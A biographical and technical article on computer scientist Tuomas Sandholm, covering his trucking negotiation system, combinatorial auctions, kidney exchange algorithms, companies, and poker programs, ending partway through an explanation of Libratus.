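# Tuomas Sandholm: his career, his systems and companies, and his views on AI

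## From Helsinki to Carnegie Mellon: studies, academic posts and honors

Tuomas Sandholm (born 1968) is a Finnish computer scientist and the Angel Jordan University Professor of Computer Science at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. His research combines artificial intelligence, economics and operations research, and he has founded several companies based on it. The public knows him mostly for Libratus and Pluribus, two programs that beat professional poker players. Specialists know him at least as well for his work on auctions in which one bid can cover a package of goods, and for the algorithms that plan kidney swaps among American transplant centers.

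Most of this work combines multiagent systems, game theory and optimization. A multiagent system consists of several programs or people, each with its own goals, that act in a shared setting. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. Optimization means finding the best of very many choices, by a stated measure and within stated limits. Sandholm's first research project, for example, was about two rival haulage firms on the same roads. Planning each firm's routes is an optimization problem, but what one firm should charge the other for carrying a load depends on what the other will accept, which is a game theory problem.

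### Finland and the trucking project

Sandholm grew up on Tammisalo, an island in eastern Helsinki, the son of a pharmacologist and a dentist who also did research. At 13 he took a week-long computer class on a machine with three kilobytes of memory, according to Pittsburgh Magazine's *Chasing Rabbits* (2017). A year later his school bought some early Apple computers, and he often had the room to himself after lessons, supervised by one of the Catholic sisters who taught there. He wrote a language-learning program and entered a computer game competition. His mother remembers that the organizers found his entry too large and complicated to accept.

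After military service, in which he trained as a pilot, Sandholm studied for a degree in industrial engineering and management science at the Helsinki University of Technology, now part of Aalto University. Aalto University's *Tuomas Sandholm applies game theory in his companies* (2020) lists his courses as a mix of corporate strategy, international marketing, systems analysis, operations research (the mathematics of planning) and artificial intelligence. He told the university that he was later glad he had taken applied mathematics seriously, because AI research became more mathematical at the end of the 1990s.

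In 1989, when Sandholm was looking for a topic for his master's thesis, two trucking companies came to the university for help because too many of their trucks drove around empty after dropping off their loads. Sandholm gave each dispatch center its own program and let the programs trade deliveries. He didn't pool the fleets under a single plan because the companies were separate businesses, and orders and available vehicles changed while the trucks were on the road.

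He built on a scheme that Reid Smith had set out a decade before. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described how computers in a network can share out work by negotiation: one machine announces a task, others bid for it, and the first awards it to a bidder. Smith's machines all served the same purpose, and nothing in the scheme fixed how much a bidder ought to ask. Sandholm (1993) filled that gap with marginal cost, the amount by which a center's total cost changes when it takes on or gives up a delivery. Write C for the deliveries a center already has, T for the set on offer, and f for the cost of the cheapest routes that serve a given set. Then

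- cost of taking on T = f(C with T added) − f(C)
- saving from giving up T = f(C) − f(C with T removed)

A trade pays whenever one center saves more than the other center's added cost. Suppose one center would save 100 by dropping a delivery that needs a special truck trip. A second center has an empty truck going home past the pickup point, and the detour would cost it 30. The first center announces the job with a maximum price of 100, and the second bids 30. Sandholm's tests set the price halfway between the two, which here is 65, so each center gains 35 without showing the other its routes.

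Real deliveries are harder than this because the saving from dropping one can depend on the others. If a truck has two stops in the same distant town, dropping one saves almost nothing, since the truck must still make the trip unless it drops both. A program that offers deliveries one at a time will never find a trade that removes both stops. Sandholm therefore let the programs bundle deliveries and bargain over each bundle as a single item, an idea he used again in his later work on auctions.

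A second difficulty was timing. To avoid delays, a center could have several binding bids open at once. By the time it won a job, its routes might have changed so that the job was no longer profitable, but it still had to take it. Careful pricing could prevent this but took longer to compute. Sandholm mostly chose the faster, riskier method and accepted an occasional unprofitable contract.

He tested the system, called TRACONET, on one week of real vehicle and delivery data from five dispatch centers around Finland, three belonging to one company and two to another. Each center's program ran on its own workstation and completed 100 to 200 cycles of bidding and awarding within half an hour. He reported considerable savings in transport cost compared with the centers' own approximate route plans, but this comparison doesn't show how close the result came to the best possible plan for all five.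 The 1993 paper describes a prototype tested on the companies' records, although Pittsburgh Magazine says the program saved the trucking company money. At a time when most people had not heard of the web, Sandholm believed TRACONET was the first application in which programs for different enterprises cooperated automatically by such methods.

The halfway price also has a weakness. A center that understates its saving when it announces a job, or overstates its cost when it bids, gets a better price as long as the deal still goes through. The formulas calculate what a job is worth to a center, but they give it no incentive to report that value truthfully. Much of Sandholm's later work addresses this problem.

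### Amherst and the contract with an exit fee

Sandholm earned his Finnish degree in 1991, and his thesis came out as a research report in 1992. He left for the University of Massachusetts Amherst to work with Victor Lesser. UMass Amherst's *Victor Lesser* describes him as a specialist in the control and organization of complex AI systems who had been on the faculty since 1977. The main dissertation prize in multiagent research is now named after Lesser.

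Lesser and Corkill's history of the laboratory traces its beginnings to 1976, when Robert Kahn of DARPA, the US defense research agency, suggested combining packet radio with cheap microprocessors to interpret sensor data. Each processor would see only part of the scene and could send only a little information to the others. Through the 1980s the group's main testbed simulated a network of this kind tracking vehicles. The lasting idea was that the machines could act without first removing every inconsistency among their partial pictures, and could settle most disagreements along the way by exchanging tentative, high-level results. These machines all shared the same goals. Work on agents with interests of their own came in the 1990s, and Lesser and Corkill list the leveled commitment contract among the products of that period.

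The leveled commitment contract addresses the trouble that binding bids had caused in TRACONET. Sandholm and Lesser first presented it in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol* at the 1996 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and published the full analysis in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (2001). Contracts usually deal with an uncertain future by making obligations conditional on future events. Sandholm and Lesser thought this impractical for automated bargaining because nobody can list all the events that matter, the combinations multiply, and sometimes only one party can see whether an event has occurred and has good reason to lie about it. Instead of conditions, their contract sets a price and an exit fee for each side, and either side may withdraw at any time by paying its fee to the other.

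In their example, a buyer wants a job done and expects another supplier to offer a price later, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, so 50 on average. The supplier expects a rival offer for its services somewhere between 0 and 110, or 55 on average. With a binding contract there is no deal, because the buyer will not pay more than 50 and the supplier will not take less than 55.

Now suppose the contract price is 52.5, the exit fee is 30 for the buyer and 20 for the supplier, and the supplier declares first whether it is leaving. The buyer will leave if it finds an outside price under 22.5, because that price plus its fee is less than 52.5. The chance of that is 22.5 percent. The supplier will leave only for an outside offer above about 87, even though any offer above 72.5, the contract price plus its own fee, would bring it more than the contract. It waits because the buyer may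 leave, in which case the supplier collects 30 instead of paying 20. With an outside offer of b, leaving brings the supplier b − 20, while staying brings b + 30 with probability 0.225 and 52.5 with probability 0.775. The two are equal when b is about 87.

Because of this reluctance, a supplier with an outside offer of 80, for example, stays in a contract that it would do better to leave if it knew the buyer was staying. Exit fees still help both sides in this example. The buyer's expected cost falls from 50 to about 45.8, and the supplier's expected income rises from 55 to about 61.7. The gain comes from cases in which one side finds a much better partner and can afford to compensate the other. This result was not obvious, because both sides play strategically, and in games with several players the freedom to act on new information can leave everyone worse off. Sandholm and Lesser also proved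 that where a binding contract is possible, a contract with exit fees can often improve on it for both sides. The proofs assume that both parties know the odds of each other's outside offers and do not mind risk, which are demanding assumptions for real firms. The paper separately analyzes what happens when one party's beliefs are biased.

### St. Louis and Pittsburgh

Sandholm received his PhD in computer science in 1996. None of the top departments offered him a post; Pittsburgh Magazine names Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford among those that overlooked him. Lesser was upset at the time, and told the magazine he had always felt the field was "too young to understand Tuomas' work." Lesser was speaking as the adviser of a favorite student, and nobody from the hiring side gives their view. But the field's own societies began giving Sandholm prizes within five years of his degree, which lends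 Lesser's view some support.

He went to Washington University in St. Louis, a less prominent department that left him free to choose his research. In 1997 he won a National Science Foundation CAREER award and founded CombineNet, a company for procurement auctions. His academic research continued his work from Amherst. *Algorithms for Optimizing Leveled Commitment Contracts* (Sandholm, Sikka and Norden, 1999) made such contracts usable by programs. Its algorithms compute, for a given price and pair of exit fees, how good an outside offer has to be before each side should leave. These thresholds form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its own threshold alone.

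Carnegie Mellon hired Sandholm in 2001. Two years later he was still an associate professor, and his group was called the Agent-Mediated Electronic Marketplaces Laboratory; it has since dropped "Agent-Mediated" from its name. The group works on equilibrium computation, automated negotiation and market design, and counts its game-playing programs, organ exchanges and combinatorial auctions as its best-known projects. Sandholm prefers problems that several groups work on at once, with a contest or shared data set for comparing their results. He calls this "performance-oriented computer science" and told Pittsburgh Magazine that it speeds up progress, especially in poker and kidney exchange.

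In February 2018 Sandholm became the first holder of a chair named after Angel Jordan, a former provost who had championed the creation of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science (Spice, 2018, *AI Pioneer Tuomas Sandholm Receives Angel Jordan Professorship*). In 2020 he became a University Professor, the highest title the university gives its faculty. His own *Biography*, in a version from 2024, also lists appointments in machine learning, computational biology and a doctoral program in algorithms and optimization, as well as the post of co-director of the university's AI initiative.

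Several of his doctoral students now lead research of their own. The Electronic Marketplaces Laboratory listed their posts on its page in about 2024:

- Vincent Conitzer (PhD 2006), professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon
- Christian Kroer (2018), assistant professor of industrial engineering and operations research at Columbia
- Noam Brown (2020), who built Libratus and Pluribus with Sandholm, research scientist at OpenAI
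- Ellen Vitercik (2021), whom Sandholm advised together with Nina Balcan, assistant professor at Stanford
- Gabriele Farina (2023), assistant professor at MIT

Conitzer and Brown both won the dissertation prize named after Lesser, and Vitercik was runner-up. Farina has continued to work on problems similar to the laboratory's. Zewe (2026) reports in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* that an AI Farina helped develop beat human experts at Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of each other's pieces.

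### Honors

Sandholm's first major prize was the Autonomous Agents Research Award of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). He is the first winner listed by IFAAMAS, the international foundation for multiagent research, and Conitzer appears on the list twenty years later. In 2003 Sandholm won the Computers and Thought Award, which the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) gives to AI researchers under 35. Carnegie Mellon News' *Computer Science Professor Wins Prestigious AI Award* explains that he was chosen for extending standard game theory to account for limits on how much real computers can calculate and communicate.

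Accounts differ on the date of the Marvin Minsky Medal, which Sandholm shares with Brown. *CSD's Sandholm, Brown To Receive Minsky Medal* (Spice, 2018) reported IJCAI's choice on 6 November 2018, but IJCAI was due to present the medal at its conference in Macao in August 2019. Sandholm lists it under 2019, which is the right year for the medal itself. The only earlier recipient was the DeepMind team behind the Go program AlphaGo.

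In 2021 he became the first Carnegie Mellon faculty member to win the John McCarthy Award, which IJCAI gives for sustained work in mid-career (Aupperlee, *Fang, Sandholm Honored for Significant Contributions to AI*, 2021). Comparable recognition from Finland first came in November 2025, when he received the Alfred Kordelin Prize, worth €50,000. The foundation's announcement, *Alfred Kordelin Prizes awarded to Tuomas Sandholm, Outi Tarkiainen and Timo Miettinen* (2025), singled out the kidney exchange and also mentioned his companies, including their defense software. The prize covers science, the arts and public education, and a composer and a philosopher received it alongside him, though the US Department of Defense's *Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellow, Prof. Tuomas Sandholm* (2025) describes it as a prize "for AI for Societal Good".

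Sandholm's latest award, in 2026, was a Test of Time honor from SIGecom, the ACM's special interest group on economics and computation. It was for a paper he wrote in 2007 with Mohammad Hajiaghayi and Robert Kleinberg. University of Maryland's *Mohammad Hajiaghayi Earns ACM SIGecom Test of Time Honors* (2026) describes the paper.

| Year | Honor | Awarding body | Reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
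| 2001 | Autonomous Agents Research Award | ACM | Research on autonomous agents; first recipient | IFAAMAS |
| 2003 | Computers and Thought Award | IJCAI | Computational economics; negotiation and coalition formation among agents with limited computing power | Carnegie Mellon News |
| 2019 (announced 2018) | Marvin Minsky Medal, with Noam Brown | IJCAI | Libratus, the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em | Spice |
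| 2021 | Robert S. Engelmore Award | AAAI | AI research and its use in electronic marketplaces, multi-player games and organ exchanges | *Biography* |
| 2021 | John McCarthy Award | IJCAI | Multiagent systems, computational economics, optimization and game playing, with real-world applications | Aupperlee |
| 2023 | Award for AI for the Benefit of Humanity | AAAI | Design and implementation of organ exchanges, and their effect on practice and policy | *Biography* |
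| 2023 | Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship | US Department of Defense | A fellowship for basic research | *Biography* |
| 2025 | Alfred Kordelin Prize | Alfred Kordelin Foundation | Combining AI, economics and operations research into solutions that benefit society | Alfred Kordelin Foundation |
| 2026 | Test of Time Award, with Hajiaghayi and Kleinberg | ACM SIGecom | The 2007 paper "Automated Online Mechanism Design and Prophet Inequalities" | University of Maryland |

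He is also a fellow of AAAI and the ACM (both 2008), the operations research society INFORMS (2014) and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (2021). The University of Zurich gave him an honorary doctorate in 2016.

The 2007 paper belongs to mechanism design, which means choosing the rules of a market or a vote so that self-interested behavior produces a wanted outcome. A seller has a few items and must accept or refuse each buyer's offer before seeing the next. The seller knows from past sales roughly what buyers tend to be willing to pay. A "prophet inequality" bounds how much such a seller loses compared with an imaginary "prophet" who knows all the offers in advance. Hajiaghayi, Kleinberg and Sandholm used these bounds to derive prices that come close to the prophet's result. They also proved that without reliable information on how many buyers will come, no set of rules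 can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best possible revenue. The paper received the 2026 SIGecom Test of Time award together with a 2004 paper on a related problem, in which the seller has no past sales to go by and must learn from the first buyers (Parkes 2026, *Parkes receives 2026 SIGecom Test of Time award*).

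## Markets and kidney exchanges, and the companies built on them

### Bidding for packages

Sandholm's trucking programs bundled deliveries because the cost of one can depend on another. Auctions have the same problem. Suppose a company wants goods carried from Pittsburgh to Chicago and other goods carried back. One carrier asks 100 for the outward trip and a second asks 100 for the return. A third will do both for 140, because its truck has to come back anyway and would otherwise come back empty.

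Suppose the company auctions the two trips separately. The third carrier could ask 70 for each, but if it wins only one, it is paid 70 for a round trip that costs it 140. It could safely ask 140 for each, but then it loses both, and the company pays 200. Palacios-Huerta, Parkes and Steinberg (2022), in *Combinatorial Auctions in Practice*, call the danger of winning only one trip "exposure risk". A combinatorial auction removes it by letting the carrier make one bid of 140 for both trips, which the company must take or refuse as a whole. By taking it, the company pays 140 instead of 200.

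Such auctions predate Sandholm's work. Rassenti, Smith and Bulfin formally introduced them in 1982 for airport runways, where a takeoff slot is useless without a landing slot at the destination, and large companies were buying transport this way by 1992. The difficulty of computing the winners held back wider use. US regulators, for instance, wanted package bids in their radio spectrum auctions but had not yet allowed them when Sandholm began this work, largely because the computation looked intractable.

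### Picking the winners

An auctioneer who can accept or reject each of 30 bids has 2^30 combinations to choose from, more than a billion, and every further bid doubles the number. The number of possible packages grows just as fast with the number of items, so an auction of 100 items has 2^100 − 1 packages. Sandholm wrote in *Algorithm for optimal winner determination in combinatorial auctions* (2002) that bidding on all of them would take longer than the life of the universe, even if everyone in the world submitted a bid every second.

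Most combinations of bids are impossible because two bids claim the same item. Even so, winner determination is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the auction. Sandholm first considered simpler methods. Listing every way to divide up the items works for about a dozen of them. Dynamic programming, which finds the best revenue for small sets of items and builds up to larger ones, handles up to 20 or 30. Fast approximate methods can't guarantee a useful share of the best revenue in general, and restricting which packages people may bid on brings back the problem that package bids were meant to solve.

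Sandholm chose to look for the exact best answer while skipping as much of the search as possible. This can work because real bidders bid on only a tiny fraction of the possible packages. For example, a seller might have three items and receive five bids: 12 for items 1 and 2 together, 9 for items 2 and 3 together, 4 for item 1, 3 for item 2 and 5 for item 3.

1. The program first removes hopeless bids. It keeps only the highest bid for each package, and drops a bid if smaller bids inside the same package add up to as much. A bid of 10 for four items goes if other people offer 4 for two of them and 7 for the other two. In this example all five bids stay.
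2. It takes the lowest-numbered unsold item and opens a branch for each bid that includes it. Item 1 gives two branches, one for the bid of 12 and one for the bid of 4. Because the order is fixed, the search never meets the same combination twice.
3. It follows a branch to the end. After the bid of 12 for items 1 and 2, item 3 sells for 5, so the total is 17. This is the best result so far.
4. On the other branch, it calculates a ceiling before going further. For each unsold item, it takes the highest price per item among the bids that are still possible. Item 2 can bring at most 4.5 (half of 9) and item 3 at most 5. With the 4 already earned from item 1, the ceiling is 13.5.
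5. Since 13.5 is less than 17, the program drops the whole branch without working out any of the combinations in it.

Here the cut removes only two combinations from the search, but in a large auction a cut near the top of the tree can remove an enormous number. It never removes the best answer, because the ceiling for a branch is never lower than the value of the best combination in it.

The version Sandholm tested starts with an optimistic revenue target and drops every branch whose ceiling falls short of it. If it finds no solution, it lowers the target by at least 5 percent and tries again. This was about a hundred times faster than searching without ceilings. On a 450 MHz workstation, the program easily handled one set of tests with 2,000 bids on 400 items. Auctions with many small packages were much harder, because more bids fit together and the search has to go deeper. All the bids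 came from random generators, so the tests are only a rough guide to auctions among real companies. In the worst case, the running time grows exponentially with the number of items but only polynomially with the number of bids. This suits auctioneers, who can decide how much to put up for sale but don't want to turn bidders away.

Later programs branch on bids instead of items. At each step they pick one bid and compare the outcomes of accepting and rejecting it. Sandholm explains in *Optimal Winner Determination Algorithms* that this helps because choosing an item forces a decision about every bid that contains it, whereas a program that branches on bids can start with whichever bid most simplifies the remaining problem. CABOB, which he built with Suri, Gilpin and Levine, works this way. It also checks whether the remaining bids have split into groups that share no items, and if so solves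 each group separately.

### CombineNet

CombineNet, the company Sandholm founded in 1997, sold this technology to large corporations for their purchasing. The buyer runs these auctions, and suppliers compete to offer the best terms. Inbound Logistics' *CombineNet* describes how a team at the chemical company DuPont used the software to buy transport. The team first decided what mattered besides price, such as service level or the handling of hazardous material on a particular route. Before the bidding began, it loaded these requirements from spreadsheets, approved the carriers that could take part and showed them how to use the system.

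Palacios-Huerta and colleagues report that CombineNet's customers rarely used package bids. Suppliers more often offered conditional discounts or stated how much they could deliver. Buyers limited the number of winners, favored existing suppliers or minority-owned businesses, and set quality requirements. After the bids were in, a buyer could change one of these rules and run the calculation again to see what the rule cost. In the example of the two trips, a company that insists on two carriers pays 200 instead of 140, and a manager can then decide whether having a second carrier is worth the extra 60.

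Sandholm reports that CombineNet handled more than 800 auctions by 2010, covering over $60 billion of spending, and saved its customers over $6 billion. Those totals imply a saving of about 10 percent, though he has also given a figure of 12.6 percent. Any such percentage depends on the baseline. Procter & Gamble bought over $3 billion of goods and services through CombineNet in the two and a half years to March 2005, with $294.8 million, or 9.6 percent, in "recommended" savings. These are the savings a proposed set of contracts would produce, and the amount a company finally pays can differ.

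Another common baseline is the buyer's existing cost. Ledyard, Olson and colleagues (2002) used it for a package auction they helped run, without CombineNet, for the logistics arm of the retailer Sears. The auction covered 854 trucking routes and cut their annual cost from about $190 million to $165 million, or 13 percent. This result makes CombineNet's percentages plausible. However, savings measured against old prices also include any general fall in freight rates and any reductions the buyer might have won through ordinary hard bargaining. CombineNet's totals come from Sandholm himself, and outsiders have little to check them against, since Palacios-Huerta and colleagues found no reliable information on most private auctions of this kind.

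The date of the company's sale is also unclear. Sandholm gives 2010, but SciQuest (2013), a maker of purchasing software, announced on 3 September 2013 that it had bought all of CombineNet's stock for about $43 million, including about $26 million in cash. CombineNet then had about 100 customers and 22 patents. A SupplyChainBrain news item on its six patents from 2010 shows that it kept its own name and products after that year. SciQuest did not mention an earlier sale in its announcement. Sandholm's date may refer to a previous change of owners or to his own departure.

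### Letting a computer design the rules

Winner determination takes the bids as given, but bidders may have reasons to exaggerate. The carrier that would do both trips for 140 might guess that its rivals want 200 between them, and ask for 190. Mechanism design addresses this through the choice of rules.

One well-known solution is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. When there is a single winner, it pays that winner what the next-best combination of bids would have cost. Here that is the other two carriers at 200, so the third carrier gets 200 whether it asks 140 or 190. If it asks more than 200, it loses the job, so it gains nothing by hiding its true cost. This guarantee depends on finding the best combination of bids exactly, which was one of Sandholm's reasons for rejecting approximate methods. The drawback is that the company pays 200, as much as it would have paid without package bids.

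In 2002 Sandholm and Vincent Conitzer, then his doctoral student, proposed automated mechanism design. Theorists usually look for rules that work across many situations, but in this approach a computer works out the rules for one particular setting. The designer enters the possible outcomes, the participants' possible preferences and their probabilities, and a goal such as revenue. The computer then searches for a table that assigns an outcome to every combination of preferences the participants might report. In the usual version, the table must ensure that nobody gains by lying and nobody does worse by taking part than by staying away.

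Suppose a seller has one item and one possible buyer, who values it at either 40 or 100. Let x be the chance of getting the item after reporting 40. The seller can charge at most 40x for that chance. A buyer who really values the item at 100 could pretend to be the other type and gain 100x − 40x = 60x. To make honesty at least as attractive, the seller can charge the high-value buyer no more than 100 − 60x. If both values are equally likely, the seller's average revenue is

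½ × 40x + ½ × (100 − 60x) = 50 − 10x

The best choice is x = 0, which means selling only at 100. If only one buyer in four has the high value, the average becomes 25 + 15x, and the best choice is x = 1, which means selling to everyone at 40. This case is simple enough to solve by hand, but there is no general formula for the auction that earns the most with several items and several bidders.

Conitzer and Sandholm also showed that a computer can quickly find the best rules for a small, fixed number of participants if the rules may include lotteries, as x does here. They showed that the problem is NP-complete in general, however, if every report must lead to a definite outcome. The table can become unmanageably large too, since ten bidders with ten possible values each need ten billion entries. Sandholm and Anton Likhodedov later reduced the work by searching only within families of auctions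 with a limited number of adjustable settings.

The results also depend on how accurate the assumed odds are. In the example, a seller who believes that half of buyers have the high value, when only a quarter do, will set the price at 100 and earn 25 on average instead of 40. Sandholm, Nina Balcan and Ellen Vitercik have since studied how much past data a seller needs before rules fitted to it will work about as well on new buyers as on the old ones.

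### Trading kidney donors

Many people with kidney failure have a relative or friend who would give them a kidney but has an incompatible blood or tissue type. In a kidney exchange, such pairs trade donors. The law forbids payment, so there are no bids, but finding the best set of trades in which no pair appears twice resembles winner determination.

Kidney exchange predates Sandholm's involvement. In *Kidney Exchange and the Alliance for Paired Donation*, Ashlagi, Rees, Roth and colleagues trace the idea to a 1986 proposal by Rapaport. Hospitals in Korea carried out exchanges in the 1990s, and the first exchange in the United States took place at Rhode Island Hospital in 2000.

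In an example with three pairs, donor 1 can give to patient 2, donor 2 can give to patient 1 or patient 3, and donor 3 can give to patient 1. A hospital that sees only the first two pairs will arrange a swap between them, which gives two transplants but leaves patient 3 without a kidney. A planner who sees all three pairs can arrange a ring of three transplants, in which donor 1 gives to patient 2, donor 2 to patient 3, and donor 3 to patient 1. This works only if nobody has already carried out the swap.

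Surgeons perform all the operations in a ring at the same time, because no contract can force a donor to give a kidney once their partner has received one. A ring of three needs six operating rooms and six surgical teams, so larger rings are rare.

A donor who asks for nothing in return can start a chain by giving a kidney to patient 1. Donor 1 then gives to patient 2, donor 2 gives to patient 3, and donor 3 is still free to help a fourth person. Every patient receives a kidney before their own donor gives one. If someone drops out, the next patient doesn't get the expected kidney, but no pair has given a kidney without receiving one. The operations can therefore take place months apart, and the chain can continue as long as the program keeps finding compatible patients.

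### The 2007 algorithm and the national exchange

A computer can easily find the best set of two-way swaps, but Abraham, Blum and Sandholm proved in *Clearing Algorithms for Barter Exchange Markets* (2007) that the problem becomes NP-hard once rings of three are allowed. The immediate difficulty was memory, because the usual approach needs a variable for each possible swap and three-way ring, and a pool of 5,000 patients can contain over 400 million of them. CPLEX, a leading commercial optimization program, ran out of memory on half of the paper's test pools with 900 patients and on all of those with 1,000.

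Their solution starts with a short list of the possible trades. The program finds the best plan using only those trades and gives each pair a value that reflects how much it contributes to the plan. It then looks for a missing trade that would produce more transplants than the values of its pairs add up to. In the example with three pairs, suppose the list contains only the swap. The best plan gives two transplants, and the values can be 1 for pair 1, 1 for pair 2 and 0 for pair 3. The ring would give three transplants, but the values of its pairs add up to only 2, so the program adds it to the list and solves again. When no such trade is left, none of the millions of trades outside the list can improve the result. This stage may produce a plan with fractions of trades, so a tree search then turns it into a plan that uses only whole trades.

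The method solved simulated pools of 10,000 patients, generated by the team from US population data, on an ordinary PC with one gigabyte of memory. Real pools were far smaller, typically about 200 pairs according to Ashlagi and colleagues, who write that short swaps and rings caused no serious computational difficulty in practice. Long chains did cause difficulty, because a pool of 150 pairs with a single unpaired donor can contain more than a million chains of up to six transplants. Other researchers developed separate algorithms for that problem.

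The first exchange to use the 2007 algorithm was the Alliance for Paired Donation, a nonprofit founded by the surgeon Michael Rees. Ashlagi and colleagues say the Alliance used it only briefly. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the nonprofit that manages the American transplant system, has used it for longer. UNOS has run its national exchange on Sandholm's algorithms since 2010, under a free license, and about 80 percent of US transplant centers belonged to the exchange by February 2023, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Sandholm Earns AAAI Award for Artificial Intelligence That Benefits Humanity*.

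Membership is a poor guide to the number of transplants. UNOS had carried out 79 transplants by the end of 2013, 52 of them that year, while the private National Kidney Registry had passed 1,000. That count is old, but it shows how much can go wrong after a computer finds a match. Hospitals and patients turn down offers, and a final blood test may show that a donor and patient are incompatible. Hospitals also tend to match their easy cases themselves and send the hard ones to the exchange.

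Because of these failures, UNOS limits how many transplants in a chain it plans at once. If each link has a one-in-five chance of failing, a planned segment of ten transplants is completed about 11 percent of the time, and a segment of four about 41 percent. Simulations at Carnegie Mellon led to a recommendation of no more than four, which UNOS adopted in October 2012. The Alliance and the Registry set no limit. Ashlagi and colleagues defend long chains because such chains reach patients whose antibodies rule out almost every donor. At the Registry, 16 of 179 chains had ten or more transplants, and those 16 provided kidneys for more than a quarter of the patients who received one through the program's exchanges.

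### Who developed the never-ending chain

Carnegie Mellon University calls Sandholm a co-inventor of never-ending chains and says his algorithms created the first one in 2006. According to Ashlagi and colleagues, however, the economists Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver and the doctors Frank Delmonico and Susan Saidman pointed out in 2006 that the transplants in a chain need not happen all at once. Rees then put the idea into practice, although many transplant specialists feared that broken chains would destroy public trust. His first chain began in July 2007 and had reached ten transplants by March 2008.

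Roth and Rees took part in this work and helped to write the account, so they have a stake in it too. But *Operation Frames and Clubs in Kidney Exchange* (2017), which Sandholm co-wrote, also credits chains to the 2006 article by Roth's group and to the 2009 *New England Journal of Medicine* report on Rees's chain, which Sandholm also co-wrote. His algorithm was in use at the Alliance by June 2007, so it may well have picked out parts of that first chain. He has a good claim to share the credit for the first never-ending chain, but others proposed the idea and a surgeon took the risk of trying it.

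The figure of 10,000 transplants often cited beside his name needs the same care. The Alfred Kordelin Foundation's *Professor Tuomas Sandholm Develops AI That Saves Lives* gives it as a worldwide total for such chains. That total includes transplants at the National Kidney Registry, which developed its matching algorithm with Ashlagi and Roth.

Sandholm has a more distinct claim to having extended the idea to other organs. In 2010 he proposed exchanges of liver lobes, and exchanges in which one pair needs a kidney and the other needs part of a liver. The first liver–kidney swap took place in 2019, and UNOS started a liver exchange among several hospitals in January 2023.

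### Optimized Markets

Sandholm has also applied these methods to advertising. From 2009 to 2011 he advised the Chinese search company Baidu on redesigning its advertising auctions. He says the redesign doubled Baidu's revenue per user and raised its market value fivefold to $50 billion within two years. The redesign may have helped, but Google also withdrew its search engine from mainland China in 2010, which removed Baidu's main foreign competitor.

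His company Optimized Markets sells software to businesses that sell advertising space. An advertising campaign is a package, much like the two truck trips. A film studio may want to reach a certain audience on television and streaming services in the week before a premiere, and half of that campaign may be worth much less to the studio than half the price. Each campaign a broadcaster accepts uses up space that other campaigns could have filled. The software is meant to help the seller decide which campaigns to take, what to charge and when to show each advertisement. It covers television, streaming, websites, mobile phones and games. In 2024 Sandholm still listed himself as the company's founder and chief executive, while also running two companies that grew out of his poker research.

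## Programs that play poker, and the companies that followed

### What hidden cards change

In an imperfect-information game, the players do not all know the same facts. Poker is the standard example because each player holds private cards, whereas in chess both players see the whole board. Sandholm's main test was heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker in which players choose how much to bet. Each player has two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and there are four rounds of betting. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.

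Suppose Anna and Ben are at the end of a poker hand with 100 in the pot. Anna's cards are equally likely to be unbeatable or worthless, and only she knows which. She can bet 100, and Ben must then either pay 100 to see her cards or fold, giving up the pot. She always bets when her cards are unbeatable. If she never bets when they are worthless, Ben will fold every time she bets, and she will win nothing beyond the pot. If she always bets when they are worthless, half her bets are bluffs, and Ben gains by paying every time because he wins 200 as often as he loses 100.

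She strikes the balance by bluffing with half of her worthless hands. A third of her bets are then bluffs, so if Ben pays, he wins 200 one time in three, loses 100 two times in three, and breaks even on average. Ben should pay half the time, so that a bluff wins 100 as often as it loses 100. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

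The value of Anna's bluff therefore depends on what Ben believes about her, including what she would do with cards she doesn't hold. This rules out a shortcut that chess programs rely on, which is to stop searching after some moves and estimate how good the position is. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain that the shortcut fails when information is hidden, and rock-paper-scissors shows why. Against an opponent who mixes the three moves evenly, each move is worth zero on average. A program that looks only at these values could play rock every time, and it would then lose to anyone who noticed.

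### Learning from regret

Sandholm's programs find approximate equilibria by playing against themselves and tracking regret, which is how much better each alternative would have done. Suppose a program plays rock and loses to paper, with a win counting 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Rock is the move it played, so the regret for rock is 0. Paper would have drawn, for a regret of 1, and scissors would have won, for a regret of 2. The program now chooses moves in proportion to these regrets, so it plays paper one third of the time, scissors two thirds, and rock never.

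If the opponent plays rock next, this mix scores ⅓ × 1 + ⅔ × (−1) = −⅓ on average. Rock would have done ⅓ better, paper 4/3 better and scissors ⅔ worse. The running totals become ⅓ for rock, 7/3 for paper and 4/3 for scissors, so the next mix is 1/12 rock, 7/12 paper and 4/12 scissors. The mix keeps changing, but when both sides learn this way, their average play over many rounds approaches an equilibrium, which here is playing each move a third of the time.

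A poker program keeps such totals for every decision it might face. In 2015 Michael Bowling's group at the University of Alberta used a regret method to essentially solve two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes. *Solution to Simplest Poker Game Is Just the Beginning* (Spice, 2015) reports that Sandholm called the result a significant milestone. Limit hold'em has about 10^13 decision points, while the no-limit game has about 10^161, too many for any computer to go through even once.

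### How Libratus works

*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes Libratus, a program with three parts. The first part shrinks the game and learns a strategy for it. Because a bet of $101 hardly differs from a bet of $100, Libratus considers only a selection of bet sizes. Late in the game, it also treats similar hands as identical, sorting the 2.4 billion situations in the last betting round into 1.25 million groups. It then plays this smaller game against itself, trying every action for one player while the other follows its current strategy, and swapping their roles after each hand. Skipping most of the actions that had already done very badly made the learning three times as fast. The resulting strategy, called the "blueprint", is detailed for the first two betting rounds and coarse for the last two.

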